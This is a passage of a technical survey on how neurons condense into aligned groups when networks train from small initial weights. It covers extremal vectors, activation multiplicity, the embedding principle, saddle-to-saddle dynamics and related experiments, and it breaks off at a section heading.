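The sign of the output weight determines which way the neuron turns. Define G(w) = w·D(w), which for this loss is the average of yᵢReLU(w·xᵢ) over the examples. G is large when the neuron responds strongly to examples with large positive labels. Neurons with positive output weights turn in the direction that increases G fastest on the unit sphere, and those with negative output weights turn in the direction that decreases it fastest.

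### An example with two data points

Let the training inputs be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both with label 1. As angles, x₁ points to 0° and x₂ to about 53°. A neuron is active on an input if its direction lies within 90° of it, which divides the circle into four ranges:

| Initial direction | Active on | D(w) | What happens if the output weight is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −37° to 90° | both | (0.8, 0.4) | turns to 26.6° |
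| 90° to 143° | x₂ only | (0.3, 0.4) | turns back past 90°, then to 26.6° |
| 143° to 270° | neither | (0, 0) | stays where it is |
| 270° to 323° | x₁ only | (0.5, 0) | turns past 323°, then to 26.6° |

A neuron active on both points has D(w) = ½(1.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.4), which points to 26.6°. Neurons active on only one point turn towards that point, which takes them into the range where they are active on both. Every active neuron with a positive output weight therefore ends up at 26.6°. The range where a neuron is active on neither point covers about 35% of all directions.

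Neurons with negative output weights turn the other way, shrinking as they turn. They stop at the edge of the inactive range, at about 143° or 270°.

To compare the two speeds in this example, suppose that every neuron starts with |a| = |w| = 0.0001/√m and that one of them, with a positive output weight, starts 60° away from the 26.6° direction. The length of D(w) is 0.894, so by the equation for v, the tangent of half the remaining angle shrinks by a factor of e^(0.894t). At t = 5 the neuron is less than 1° away. No neuron can have grown by more than a factor of 87 by then, so the network's output on either point is still below 0.0001. The group doesn't become large enough to affect the loss until about t = 10.

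After that, the group can fit both labels without turning any further. It needs a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … = (1, 0.5), which gives an output of 1 on x₁ and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 on x₂. The vector (1, 0.5) also points to 26.6°. The layer's effective width near the data is one, however many neurons it has.

### Extremal vectors

A neuron that points along (0.8, 0.4) is active on exactly the examples that produce (0.8, 0.4) as its D(w), so it stops turning. Following Maennel and colleagues, *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) calls a non-zero D extremal if either D or −D produces the activation pattern that gave rise to D. These vectors correspond to the critical points of G on the sphere of unit-length directions. The other two non-zero vectors in the table are not extremal. For instance, (0.5, 0) arises only for neurons that are active on x₁ and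 inactive on x₂, but a neuron pointing along (0.5, 0) is active on x₂, and one pointing along (−0.5, 0) is inactive on both examples.

Each activation pattern contains at most one extremal vector, so the data limit how many groups early alignment can produce, however wide the layer is. With n examples in d dimensions, the number of patterns is at most 3ⁿ and grows no faster than nᵈ as n increases. The actual number of extremal vectors is usually far smaller. Boursier and Flammarion report that studies that followed training to the end on particular kinds of data had only one or two, except for a study of the XOR problem (in which the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign), which had four. Maennel and colleagues found in experiments that the number depends on both the function being fitted and the positions of the inputs. No general rule for the number is known.

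### A theorem for weights of definite size

Maennel and colleagues analysed the limit of infinitely small initial weights. Boursier and Flammarion proved a version for initial weights of a definite size. In their network, each initial weight is λ/√m times a random number of ordinary size, where m is the width. The main assumptions are:

- The training examples come from a continuous probability distribution, which rules out exact coincidences in the data.
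- Each neuron's output weight starts at least as large as the length of its input weights.
- G has no saddle points.
- λ is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width.

Let D_max be the greatest length of D(w) over all w, and choose any ε below 1/3. The theorem describes the network at time ε·log(1/λ)/D_max. Up to then, no output weight has grown by more than a factor of λ^(−2ε), so all weights are still small. Apart from a small set of exceptions, each neuron is either inactive on all the examples or aligned with an extremal vector. An aligned neuron is at a local maximum of G if its output weight is positive and at a local minimum if it is negative. The exceptions are neurons that initially point almost exactly the wrong way, because these can take arbitrarily long to begin turning. The theorem requires that a neuron whose weights reach exactly zero stays at zero, as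 it does in standard software.

The remaining misalignment is of order λ^(ε|D|/D_max), where |D| is the length of the extremal vector. For λ = 0.000001 and ε = 0.3, this is about 0.016 for the longest extremal vector and 0.13 for a vector half as long, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee is therefore loose unless λ is extremely small. Neurons may align better than guaranteed, as in the two-point example, where the error was already below 1° at a much larger λ.

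Because the threshold for λ doesn't depend on the width, the theorem still holds as the layer becomes infinitely wide. On the map of Luo and colleagues, a network whose layers both start at size λ/√m lies on the critical line for every fixed λ. So the neurons of a wide network can also align outside the condensed regime, if λ is small enough.

It is less clear how small the initialization must be in practice. Boursier and Flammarion give a formula for the threshold, but they do not know how it changes with the number of examples or the dimension for general data. The condition on saddle points also limits the theorem. A neuron that passes close to a saddle point of G can slow down without limit, so no fixed time is long enough for all neurons. Saddle points never occur for two-dimensional data, which includes the case of a network with one input and a bias. They can occur for more complex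 data, for which Boursier and Flammarion prove a variant of the theorem with a stronger condition on the individual neurons.

### Smooth activation functions

A ReLU neuron is unaffected by the examples on which it is inactive, however small its weights are, which is why several extremal vectors can exist. A tanh neuron with tiny weights responds to every example, and does so nearly linearly. In *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training*, Zhou and colleagues showed that in this case the number of directions the weights condense onto depends on the shape of the activation function at zero.

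The multiplicity p of an activation function is the order of its first non-zero derivative at zero. Tanh has multiplicity 1 because its slope at zero is non-zero. The function x·tanh(x) behaves like x² near zero and has multiplicity 2, and x²·tanh(x) behaves like x³ and has multiplicity 3. Most common smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid, softplus and GELU, have multiplicity 1. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the definition does not apply to it.

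For small weights, a Taylor expansion gives σ′(w·x) ≈ c(w·x)^(p−1), where c is a constant. The equation for the input weights becomes

dw/dt ≈ (ac/n) × the sum of rᵢ(w·xᵢ)^(p−1)xᵢ over all examples.

A neuron stops turning when the right-hand side is parallel to w. If p = 1, the factor (w·xᵢ)^(p−1) equals 1 and the sum is the same vector for every neuron, so neurons can settle only along this vector or opposite to it. In the example with two data points, every tanh neuron has D = (0.8, 0.4), including those in the range where a ReLU neuron would be inactive. If the output weights start at least as large as the input weights, neurons with positive output weights turn to 26.6° and those with negative ones turn to 206.6°. Opposite tanh neurons nearly merge when w·x is small, so the layer again acts like one neuron.

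In the second case, Zhou and colleagues analysed a layer with a single input and a bias, for any p. Each neuron then has two input weights, and the condition for a fixed direction becomes a polynomial equation of degree p in their ratio. This equation has at most p solutions, and each solution gives two opposite directions, so there are at most 2p directions.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that at most 2p directions attract neurons, for any number of inputs. Counting all fixed directions cannot prove this, because some of them do not attract neurons. When p = 2, the equation for w is dw/dt ≈ aNw, where N is a symmetric matrix built from the data, and the fixed directions are the eigenvectors of N. A neuron with d input weights has d perpendicular lines of fixed directions, or 2d directions, which exceeds the conjectured maximum of 4 when d is above 2. But only two of these lines attract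 neurons when the eigenvalues are distinct. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue attracts neurons with positive output weights, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue attracts neurons with negative output weights. This gives four directions, as conjectured. For larger p, the fixed directions are the solutions of a system of higher-order polynomial equations in many variables, and Zhou and colleagues describe the general problem as very difficult.

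### Tests of the multiplicity rule

Zhou and colleagues tested the rule on a network with 5 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 1 output. They trained it on 80 points from a sum of five sine waves, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 0.005. After 100 passes through the data, the tanh neurons had condensed onto one line, meaning a pair of opposite directions. Neurons with x·tanh(x) condensed onto two lines, and those with x²·tanh(x) onto three. Networks with sigmoid and softplus activations, which have multiplicity 1, condensed onto one line.

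Another experiment used a network with five hidden layers of 18 neurons and a different activation function in each layer. From first to last, these were x²·tanh(x), x·tanh(x), sigmoid, tanh and softplus. The neurons condensed onto three lines in the first layer, two in the second and one in each of the others. The number of lines in each layer matched the multiplicity of its activation function, even though all the layers were training together.

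Another test used an image classifier based on ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers kept ReLU activations and ordinary initial weights in the convolutional part and attached fully connected layers with 1,024 neurons each. Only these layers started from small weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.00003 in the first. In that first layer, tanh neurons condensed onto two opposite directions, sigmoid and softplus neurons onto one direction, and x·tanh(x) neurons onto two lines. With tanh, the classifier performed about as well as one with ordinary initial weights throughout.

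In a network with one input, the multiplicity also determined the shape of the early output. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 neurons on a sum of two sine waves. Early in training, the output was almost exactly a straight line when the activation function was tanh, a parabola when it was x·tanh(x) and a cubic curve when it was x²·tanh(x). This check is useful because it doesn't require judging which blocks in a heatmap count as separate groups.

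All these results concern the early stage of training, which Zhou and colleagues define as the period before the loss falls to 70% of its initial value. Simple data can produce fewer directions than the maximum. Their experiments support the rule for p = 1, 2 and 3, but they examined different networks at different points in training and did not report how much the results varied between random seeds. They also trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, whereas their theory assumes gradient flow.

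Chen and colleagues call the theoretical argument heuristic because it does not follow the weights over time. It identifies the directions in which a neuron could settle under the approximate equation, but it does not bound the difference between that equation and real training. Their theorem on alignment with a single axis supplies that bound for two-layer networks with p = 1. For higher multiplicities, the rule is still supported only by the approximate equation and experiments.

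### Networks with two hidden layers

Adding a hidden layer changes how fast small weights grow. In a two-layer network, each layer's weights change at a rate proportional to the other layer's weights, so growth is exponential. With two hidden layers, the rate for each layer is proportional to the product of the other two layers' weights. Growth then resembles the solution of dz/dt = z², which stays small for a long time and then goes to infinity at a finite time.

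Chen and Luo proved in *On the Dynamics of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2024) that the simplified equations for small weights behave this way for almost all random initial weights. The real weights stay finite, but they grow until the simplified equations no longer describe them, so the result shows that training escapes the region of tiny weights. If the initial weights have standard deviation ε, the escape takes time proportional to 1/ε, compared with log(1/ε) in a two-layer network, so the loss stays on a plateau for longer.

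In these equations, the input weights of the first hidden layer change only along the sum of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. The part of each weight vector perpendicular to this direction stays at its initial size, so a neuron aligns if the weight vector's component along this direction keeps growing. Chen and Luo proved that this happens for every neuron in the layer under an additional "final stage condition", which requires the contributions that pass through different neurons to reinforce one another. They also proved that the condition persists once it holds, but not that training reaches it.

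Their evidence for this step comes from a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on 100 points of the function tanh(x). The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.000025. During the plateau, a measure of how fully part of the condition was met rose overall, with temporary peaks and drops. The first-layer neurons condensed along the predicted direction as the plateau ended. Smaller initial weights made the condition more stable. The measure's irregular rise suggests why a proof is hard, since no simple quantity increases steadily until the condition holds.

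### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional layer, each neuron applies a small filter at every position of an image, so its input weights are the filter's weights. In *Understanding the Initial Condensation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the filters of a two-layer convolutional network align with a single axis as the number of filters goes to infinity. The proof requires the product of the two layers' initial scales to shrink faster than 1 divided by the number of filters, which is the same boundary as for fully connected layers that start at equal scales.

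For tiny weights the equations are again linear, with a matrix Z that depends on the images and labels. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest singular values of Z, the component of the weights along the leading singular vector grows like e^(λ₁t) and the next one like e^(λ₂t). The ratio of the first component to the second therefore grows like e^((λ₁−λ₂)t), and the proof requires λ₁ > λ₂. The researchers found a large gap between λ₁ and λ₂ for CIFAR-10 images. The theorem also assumes an activation function of multiplicity 1 and requires every pixel value to be bounded away from zero, which rules out images with black pixels stored as zeros.

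For CIFAR-10 images, the leading direction is close to a filter with equal weights, which computes the average brightness of a patch. In 50 trials with 500 random images each, the cosine similarity between the two averaged at least 0.99 in each of the three colour channels. Early in training, all filters therefore compute nearly the same blurred version of the image, up to sign.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a network with three convolutional layers of tanh filters, a case the theorem does not cover. When its accuracy was still below 20%, nearly all filters in each layer pointed in one of two opposite directions, though the first layer also had a second pair of opposite directions. The filters still formed clear groups when the network classified all its training images correctly. Filters also condensed in networks with ReLU and sigmoid activations.

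### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. A bias-free ReLU network with L layers of weights is homogeneous with power L. In *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, Kumar and Haupt (2024) studied networks with a power above 2, including deep ones. They proved that if the weights start small enough, they stay small early in training and either remain close to zero or approximately converge in direction.

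The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the correlation between the network's outputs and the labels, with the total length of the weights held fixed. For a single ReLU neuron, the function G has a similar role. But the theorem concerns a single vector of all the network's weights. This vector can settle in a direction even if the neurons in a layer all point in different directions, so the theorem establishes condensation only if we also know what the limiting directions look like. Boursier and Flammarion add that Kumar and Haupt's 2024 work on early alignment does not specify how small the initial weights must be.

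### A one-layer transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers as well as ordinary ones. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine how much each position in a text draws on the others, and the value matrix transforms the information passed between them. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) analyses a transformer with one attention layer followed by a tanh layer, trained to sort sequences into two classes.

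If the query and key matrices are tiny, every position gives equal weight to all positions, so the attention layer averages the sequence. To leading order, the loss then depends only on the value matrix and the two matrices of the tanh layer. These three follow the same equations as the matrices in the network with two hidden layers, while the query and key matrices hardly change. Chen and Luo proved that the columns of the value matrix align with the axis given by the label-weighted sum of the input vectors. Each column holds the input weights for one component of the layer's output, so this alignment is condensation in the usual sense. The proof again assumes a version of the final stage condition.

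The query and key matrices change in a second stage. Chen and Luo assume that the other matrices have nearly stopped changing by then and that the query and key matrices are still small. W_Q then changes at the rate FW_K and W_K at the rate FᵀW_Q, where F is a fixed matrix, so the equations are linear. Both matrices grow fastest along the singular vectors for the largest singular value of F. If this value is unique, each matrix divided by its norm approaches a rank-1 matrix. If several singular values tie for the largest, the limit can have a higher rank, and its rows need not share a direction.

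In a one-layer transformer trained on synthetic sequences, the loss fell while groups formed in the value matrix and the tanh layer. The loss then stayed on a plateau, during which the ranks of the query and key matrices dropped sharply. Within 200 steps, nearly all neurons and pairs of neurons satisfied the condition for the first stage. Chen and Luo saw the same sequence in a two-layer transformer trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their theory covers only two-class problems, so the experiments give the two-stage description some support beyond the theory. This support does not extend to standard transformers, because Chen and Luo left out layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations in most transformers.

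### Stochastic gradient descent and the final shares

Gradient flow proofs leave out the randomness of actual training, in which each step uses only a few examples. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves an alignment result for stochastic gradient descent with a single example per step. The theorem also covers training after the first phase, until the network fits its target. It applies to ReLU networks of width two or more, with both layers trained at a constant step size and without weight decay.

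The target is linear, f(x) = βθ·x for a unit vector θ, and the inputs are Gaussian. Every neuron is active on half of the inputs, and the vector D(w), averaged over all inputs, is βθ/2 for every w. Neurons with positive output weights therefore turn towards θ, and those with negative output weights turn towards −θ.

Two opposite ReLU neurons can represent a linear function, so the target needs only one neuron in each of these directions. In a wider layer, opposite pairs along other directions can add up to the same target. For example, pairs at 60° and −60° can add up to the function x₁, even though none of the four neurons points along the x₁ axis. Tsikouras and colleagues show that such fits exist at every width from four neurons up. Each has zero loss and zero gradient, so training that started at one would not change the weights. When all the neurons align, the cause must be the path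 training takes from small weights, because aligned solutions have no lower loss than these.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every neuron comes close to θ or −θ and stays there while the neurons grow and the network fits the target. The growth phase is the harder part of the proof because growing neurons begin to affect one another's errors, which could disrupt their alignment. Tsikouras and colleagues show that neurons near the same direction stabilise one another on average, and that neurons near opposite directions interact only weakly because few inputs activate both.

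The initial weights also determine how much each neuron finally contributes. Let B be the component of a neuron's input weights along its final direction. During alignment, |a| and B each grow in proportion to the other, so their sum grows exponentially and their difference decays. The neuron's final amplitude is therefore proportional to the square of the initial value of |a| + B. Suppose three neurons start with |a| and |w| equal to 1 in some small unit, the first already aligned, the second at right angles to its final direction and the third 120° away from it. Their initial sums are 2, 1 and 0.5, so their final amplitudes are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1.

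In an experiment with 1,000 neurons and two inputs, all neurons were first within 0.05 radians (about 3°) of their final directions at step 3,540, and the loss fell below one millionth at step 6,440. In 60 runs with 20 inputs and 4, 16 or 64 neurons, the predicted and actual shares had a correlation of at least 0.948 on a logarithmic scale at each width, and the median error was at most about 9%. Predicting individual shares is a more demanding test of the theory than checking that two groups are present.

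The result is limited to linear targets, Gaussian inputs and very small initial weights. All exact fits of a linear target compute the same function, so here condensation changes how the network represents the function but not its predictions for new inputs. The effective width is two in each case, but merging neurons with the same direction reduces only the aligned networks to that width.

### After the first phase

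Once the output is no longer close to zero, the errors change and so does D(w), so the directions from the first phase are not always the final ones. Suppose the two points from the earlier example have labels 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. Neurons active on both points first align with (1.1, 0.8), at 36°. A single group can fit the labels only along (1, 1.75), at 60°, so it has to turn another 24° as it grows. The neurons can turn together because they are all active on both points and therefore have the same D(w). This argument fails when different neurons in the group are active on different examples.

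If there are several extremal vectors, their groups also become important at different times. Maennel and colleagues showed that a group grows exponentially at a rate given by the length of its extremal vector. If two groups start at a size of 0.000001 and grow at rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the second has only reached 0.01 when the first reaches 1. The first group then begins to reduce the errors, which changes the growth rate and direction of the second. This is one way a network can learn in steps even though all its neurons aligned at the start.

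For infinitely small initial weights, Maennel and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network ends up at one of finitely many functions, which depend on the training data and not on the width. For example, if all labels are positive and all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, a network with biases has only one extremal vector, for neurons active on every example. The trained network then computes a function that a single neuron could compute, which generally cannot fit the labels. Maennel and colleagues consider this limit too strict as a model of practice. With small but finite weights, some neurons may still point elsewhere when the first phase ends, and these can grow later to fit the remaining error. However, Boursier and Flammarion construct a set of three points on which alignment leaves a network of any width permanently unable to fit the data.

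Proofs that follow ReLU networks through all of training exist only for special data, such as perpendicular inputs, inputs at acute angles to one another, or the linear target of Tsikouras and colleagues. Most of these cases have one or two extremal vectors. The proofs do not cover a layer that starts with one or two groups and keeps adding more, as the networks in the earlier experiments did.

A new group can form only if aligned neurons separate again. Two neurons with exactly the same input and output weights would never separate, because they would receive the same update at every step. Any split therefore depends on the differences that remain after alignment. The theorems show that these differences are small, but not when training will amplify them.

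## Narrow solutions inside wide networks

The proofs about early alignment follow the weights over time. Another explanation of condensation looks at how the loss varies across all possible weight settings. Because the neurons in a layer are interchangeable, a wide network has settings at which it behaves exactly like a narrower one. At these settings, its neurons form groups, and training can slow down or stop.

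### Identical neurons stay identical

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, does not change the function that the network computes. Because of this permutation symmetry, all neurons in the layer obey the same equations. For a general activation function, the gradient-flow equations given earlier for ReLU neurons become

da/dt = the average of rᵢσ(w·xᵢ),

dw/dt = a × the average of rᵢσ′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ.

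The error rᵢ belongs to the whole network, so it is the same for every neuron, and neurons with identical weights never separate.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) lists other relations that gradient flow preserves. If one ReLU neuron's input and output weights are all twice those of another, they stay twice as large. A ReLU or tanh neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero. Each such relation lowers the number of neurons the layer needs by one, and training cannot raise that number again. The same holds for the filters of a convolutional layer and the heads of an attention layer, which are also parallel and interchangeable.

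Random initial weights never satisfy these relations exactly, so the symmetry does not explain why neurons come together. The noise in stochastic gradient descent can pull them towards equal weights, but gradient flow has no noise. Xu and colleagues add a counting argument in their overview. If the shared equation has a finite number of stable points and the layer has more neurons than that, many neurons will move to the same points. This describes early alignment well, but the errors later change, and the equation changes with them. Once the network fits every example, all errors are zero and every neuron stops. The argument therefore does not explain grouping in a network that fits its data before its neurons have moved far.

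### Splitting one neuron

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the loss gradient is zero. It can be a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss, or a saddle point, where some small changes lower it and others raise it. Gradient flow that starts at a critical point stays there, and gradient flow near one moves slowly.

Suppose that a narrow two-layer network is at a critical point and that one of its neurons has input weights w and output weight 3. Replace this neuron with two neurons that both have input weights w, and give them output weights 1 and 2. The wider network is also at a critical point, as a check of each gradient confirms:

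- **The errors.** The two neurons contribute σ(w·x) + 2σ(w·x) = 3σ(w·x), so the network computes the same function as before and every rᵢ is unchanged.
- **The two output weights.** The gradient for an output weight is minus the average of rᵢσ(w·xᵢ), which does not contain the output weight itself. Both copies therefore have the original neuron's gradient, which was zero.
- **The two sets of input weights.** The gradient for the input weights is the output weight times a vector V, where V is minus the average of rᵢσ′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ. In the narrow network 3V = 0, so V = 0. The copies have gradients V and 2V, which are also zero.
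- **All other weights.** The other neurons have the same weights and the same errors as before, so their gradients are still zero.

The shares can be any two numbers that add up to 3, such as 4 and −1, so a single critical point of the narrow network becomes a line of critical points in the wider one. If the neuron has several output weights, all of them must be split between the copies in the same ratio.

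Fukumizu and Amari discovered this hierarchy of critical points in two-layer networks in 2000. In *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved a general version for fully connected networks of any depth. For every critical point of a network, every wider network of the same depth has critical points with the same output function. This embedding principle holds for any training data and any differentiable loss and activation function. It also holds for ReLU if one assigns a value to its slope at the kink. In the lecture *From condensation to loss landscape analysis*, Zhang (2025) describes embedding as the "inverse" of condensation because it turns a narrow layer into a wide, condensed one.

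Each added neuron usually adds at least one dimension to the set of critical points. In a tanh network with 500 neurons, Zhang gives 499 dimensions for solutions that need one neuron, 498 for those that need two and 497 for those that need three. Simpler functions therefore have larger sets of critical points. But the network has about 1,500 weights, and a 499-dimensional set has zero volume in a 1,500-dimensional space, so the size of these sets alone does not make training likely to reach them.

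### How a minimum can become a saddle

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the loss curves around a critical point. The loss curves upwards along directions with positive eigenvalues and downwards along those with negative ones. A critical point with at least one negative eigenvalue is a strict saddle, which training can leave after a small push along a downward-curving direction.

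In *Embedding Principle*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that embedding can increase but never decrease the number of positive, zero or negative Hessian eigenvalues. Downward directions remain because any change to the narrow network's weights has a counterpart in the wide network that changes the output, and therefore the loss, in the same way. A strict saddle thus remains a strict saddle at every greater width, while a local minimum may become a strict saddle.

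Splitting a neuron can create new directions that lower the loss, because two copies can move in ways that a single neuron cannot. Suppose a neuron with output weight a is split into two equal halves. If the input weights of one half change to w + u and those of the other to w − u, their first-order effects cancel and the output changes by about ½aσ″(w·x)(u·x)². The loss falls if this change reduces the errors on average. If it increases them, an unequal split with one negative share, such as 3 split into 4 and −1, reverses the sign of the effect. So unless the effect on the loss is zero for every u, at least some of the embedded points are saddles.

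In the 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved a similar condition for deeper networks. A local minimum can become a strict saddle in some wider network unless one part of its Hessian, where the errors multiply second derivatives of the output, is zero. This part is zero when the network fits its data perfectly, as expected, since a perfect fit is still a minimum at any width. They leave open whether there are also non-trivial cases that no embedding can turn into a strict saddle.

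In a numerical check in their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a network of two tanh neurons to a critical point where all Hessian eigenvalues were positive. Replacing one neuron with two equal copies produced one clearly negative eigenvalue, and replacing it with three copies produced two. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, the number of clearly negative eigenvalues rose from three to five to seven.

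ReLU neurons behave differently because σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink. For example, suppose a network without biases has two training points, x = 1 and x = −1, both with label 1. A single neuron with input and output weights of 1 fits the first point and outputs 0 at the second. This is a local minimum, since no small change makes the neuron active at x = −1. Splitting the neuron does not help, because both copies are inactive there too. Adding a neuron with zero weights does help. If its input weight becomes −0.1 and its output weight 0.1, the output at x = −1 rises to 0.01 and the loss falls.

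### Where networks of different widths pause

Training sometimes passes close to these embedded points. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained 500 tanh neurons on 50 points, starting from small weights. The loss stayed on a plateau while the network's output almost matched the best fit of a single tanh neuron. A one-neuron network could not have improved on that fit, but the 500-neuron network later matched the best fit of three neurons, which passed through all the data.

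They also examined a plateau of a 400-neuron ReLU network trained on 1,000 MNIST images. After they removed the neurons with very small amplitudes, the remaining ones formed 58 groups with cosine similarities of at least 0.9. They merged each group into one neuron and continued training. The smaller network soon plateaued at the same loss as the original, and the two networks agreed on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. This is better evidence than matching losses alone, because the smaller network was built from the wide network's own groups.

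Xu and colleagues compared widths more systematically in their overview. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on the four-kink target described earlier, 50 times per width, with 100,000 passes through the data each time. For each width, they measured the fraction of training time that the loss spent in each small range of values. The loss tended to stay near similar values across widths, but wider networks were more likely to spend time at the lower ones.

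The result suggests a reason not to train the narrow network directly. A four-neuron network has a perfect solution for this target, but training can get stuck before reaching it, at a point that a wider network can leave. A practitioner can instead train the wide network and then merge its neurons. Real data adds another problem, because nobody knows the required width in advance.

The experiment does not establish why the wider networks did better. Two networks can have the same loss but compute different functions, and a long pause means the gradient is small but doesn't show what kind of critical point is nearby. The Hessian theorem requires an activation function with a second derivative, so it does not directly apply to ReLU. A wide ReLU layer also has more small neurons with different random directions, so it is more likely that one of them is active on just the examples the network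 still gets wrong.

### From one saddle to the next

If training passes near a series of embedded points, each of which needs more neurons than the last, the number of groups can grow in steps. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The loss barely changes near each saddle and drops quickly between saddles.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham explain the steps using the relations that gradient flow preserves. At a saddle with effective width h, a suitable small push breaks exactly one relation and raises the effective width to h + 1. The remaining relations hold for the rest of training, so the network can only move towards a critical point that needs at most h + 1 neurons. Real training does not make such careful pushes, but it can follow nearly the same path if one direction or one neuron grows much faster than the others.

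In two-layer linear networks, which have no activation function, the data make the weights grow faster in some directions than in others. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two largest singular values of the matrix of correlations between inputs and labels, and let ε be the size of the initial weights. When the weights in the fastest direction reach a size of about 1, those in the next direction have a size of about ε^(1−s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.0001 and s₂ half of s₁, this is 0.01. All neurons therefore share the fastest direction at first, and the network gains further directions one at a time.

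In networks whose units are quadratic in their input weights, the initial weights determine which unit grows first. A simplified equation for a unit's size v is dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the larger reaches its full size of 1 at t = 499, when the smaller is still only 1/501, or about 0.002.

If these explanations are right, adding units should barely affect a linear network but should shorten the plateaus in the quadratic case, because the largest initial values lie closer together in a bigger sample. Simulations with linear networks and a simplified form of attention confirmed both predictions. When the singular values were all equal, the later plateaus disappeared in the linear networks but not in the attention model, also as predicted.

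Effective width can increase without the number of groups increasing. In a linear network with two learned directions, the neurons can point anywhere in a plane. In the quadratic case, the layer is effectively narrow because most units are close to zero, so the active units need not share a direction. Only the ReLU networks showed the pattern expected of condensation, with weights on one ray during the plateau and on two at the end. Zhang, Saxe and Latham simulated these networks but did not analyse their dynamics.

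They also argue that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Small tanh neurons line up along one axis, but their input weights have different lengths, so they do not stay equivalent to a single neuron as they grow. The 500-neuron run shows that a tanh network can still pause near a one-neuron solution, but one run on one simple target does not show how common such pauses are.

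*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies saddles in homogeneous networks, including deep ones, where some neurons have zero input and output weights. If training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, and the weights of these neurons remain small but converge in direction. This is the same process as early alignment, except that the network has already learned part of the task, so the remaining errors take the place of the labels.

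This result suggests that new groups can form without an existing group splitting, because neurons that stayed small through the first phase can align in a new direction and then grow. Kumar and Haupt observed in experiments, but did not prove, that training moved to another saddle after escaping the previous one, and that some neurons still had zero weights there.

Their algorithm, Neuron Pursuit, imitates this process. It starts by training a network with one neuron in each hidden layer. It then adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights, trains the larger network, and repeats these two steps. The experiments show that networks can learn when they grow this way, but this is only indirect evidence about ordinary training, in which all the neurons are present from the start and nobody chooses their directions.

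The full sequence has been proved only for special cases. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proves it for two-layer networks that learn a certain class of functions from Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions about how stochastic gradient descent runs. For deep ReLU networks, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses the escape from the first saddle, where all weights are zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ exceeds every other by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 for the sixteenth layer. Deeper layers are therefore closer to low rank, a weaker property than condensation. Kumar and Haupt describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

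### Whether training reaches these points

The embedding principle shows that condensed critical points exist, but not that training reaches them. In the 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues only conjecture that training favours the critical points of narrow networks. Xu and colleagues note a similar gap in their weight-decay paper, where the objective penalises large weights. Solutions with few neurons exist there too, but this does not show that gradient-based training leads to them.

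The shape of the loss alone cannot explain condensation, which also depends on the path that training takes. A network has the same loss function, and so the same embedded critical points, whether training starts from small or large weights. Yet small initial weights lead to condensation, while large ones can leave the neurons almost unchanged. In simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham, larger initial weights gradually shortened the plateaus, and training passed farther from the saddles.

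Early alignment is part of the explanation because it brings small random weights close to a condensed arrangement. Kumar and Haupt report that, for homogeneous networks, their earlier work covers the next step, in which the weights leave the region near zero and approach a first saddle. Their new theorem describes how small neurons align near such saddles. There is still no general proof that training continues from there to a second saddle and eventually to a good fit. Training does not always get that far, and Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example shows that extra neurons do not guarantee an escape.

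This account gives no reason to expect condensation when the initial weights are large and random. Such weights are almost certainly far from any setting with a low effective width, and the network can fit its data before its neurons align. If the neurons still condense, something else in the training method must cause it.

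## Experiments that change the training method

In their weight-decay paper, Xu and colleagues start from large initial weights and still end with a condensed layer. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights, so every training step also shrinks each weight by a small fraction. Their main experiment uses 200 ReLU neurons and a single input. The target function is flat between −1/3 and 1/3 and rises with slope 0.2 on both sides. The four training points are at x = −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. All weights start with a standard deviation of 200^(−0.4), or about 0.12, so g = 0.4, which is in the linear regime. Training runs for 80,000 steps with λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1. Every step uses all four points, so each step is one epoch (a full pass through the data).

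### Fitting first, condensing later

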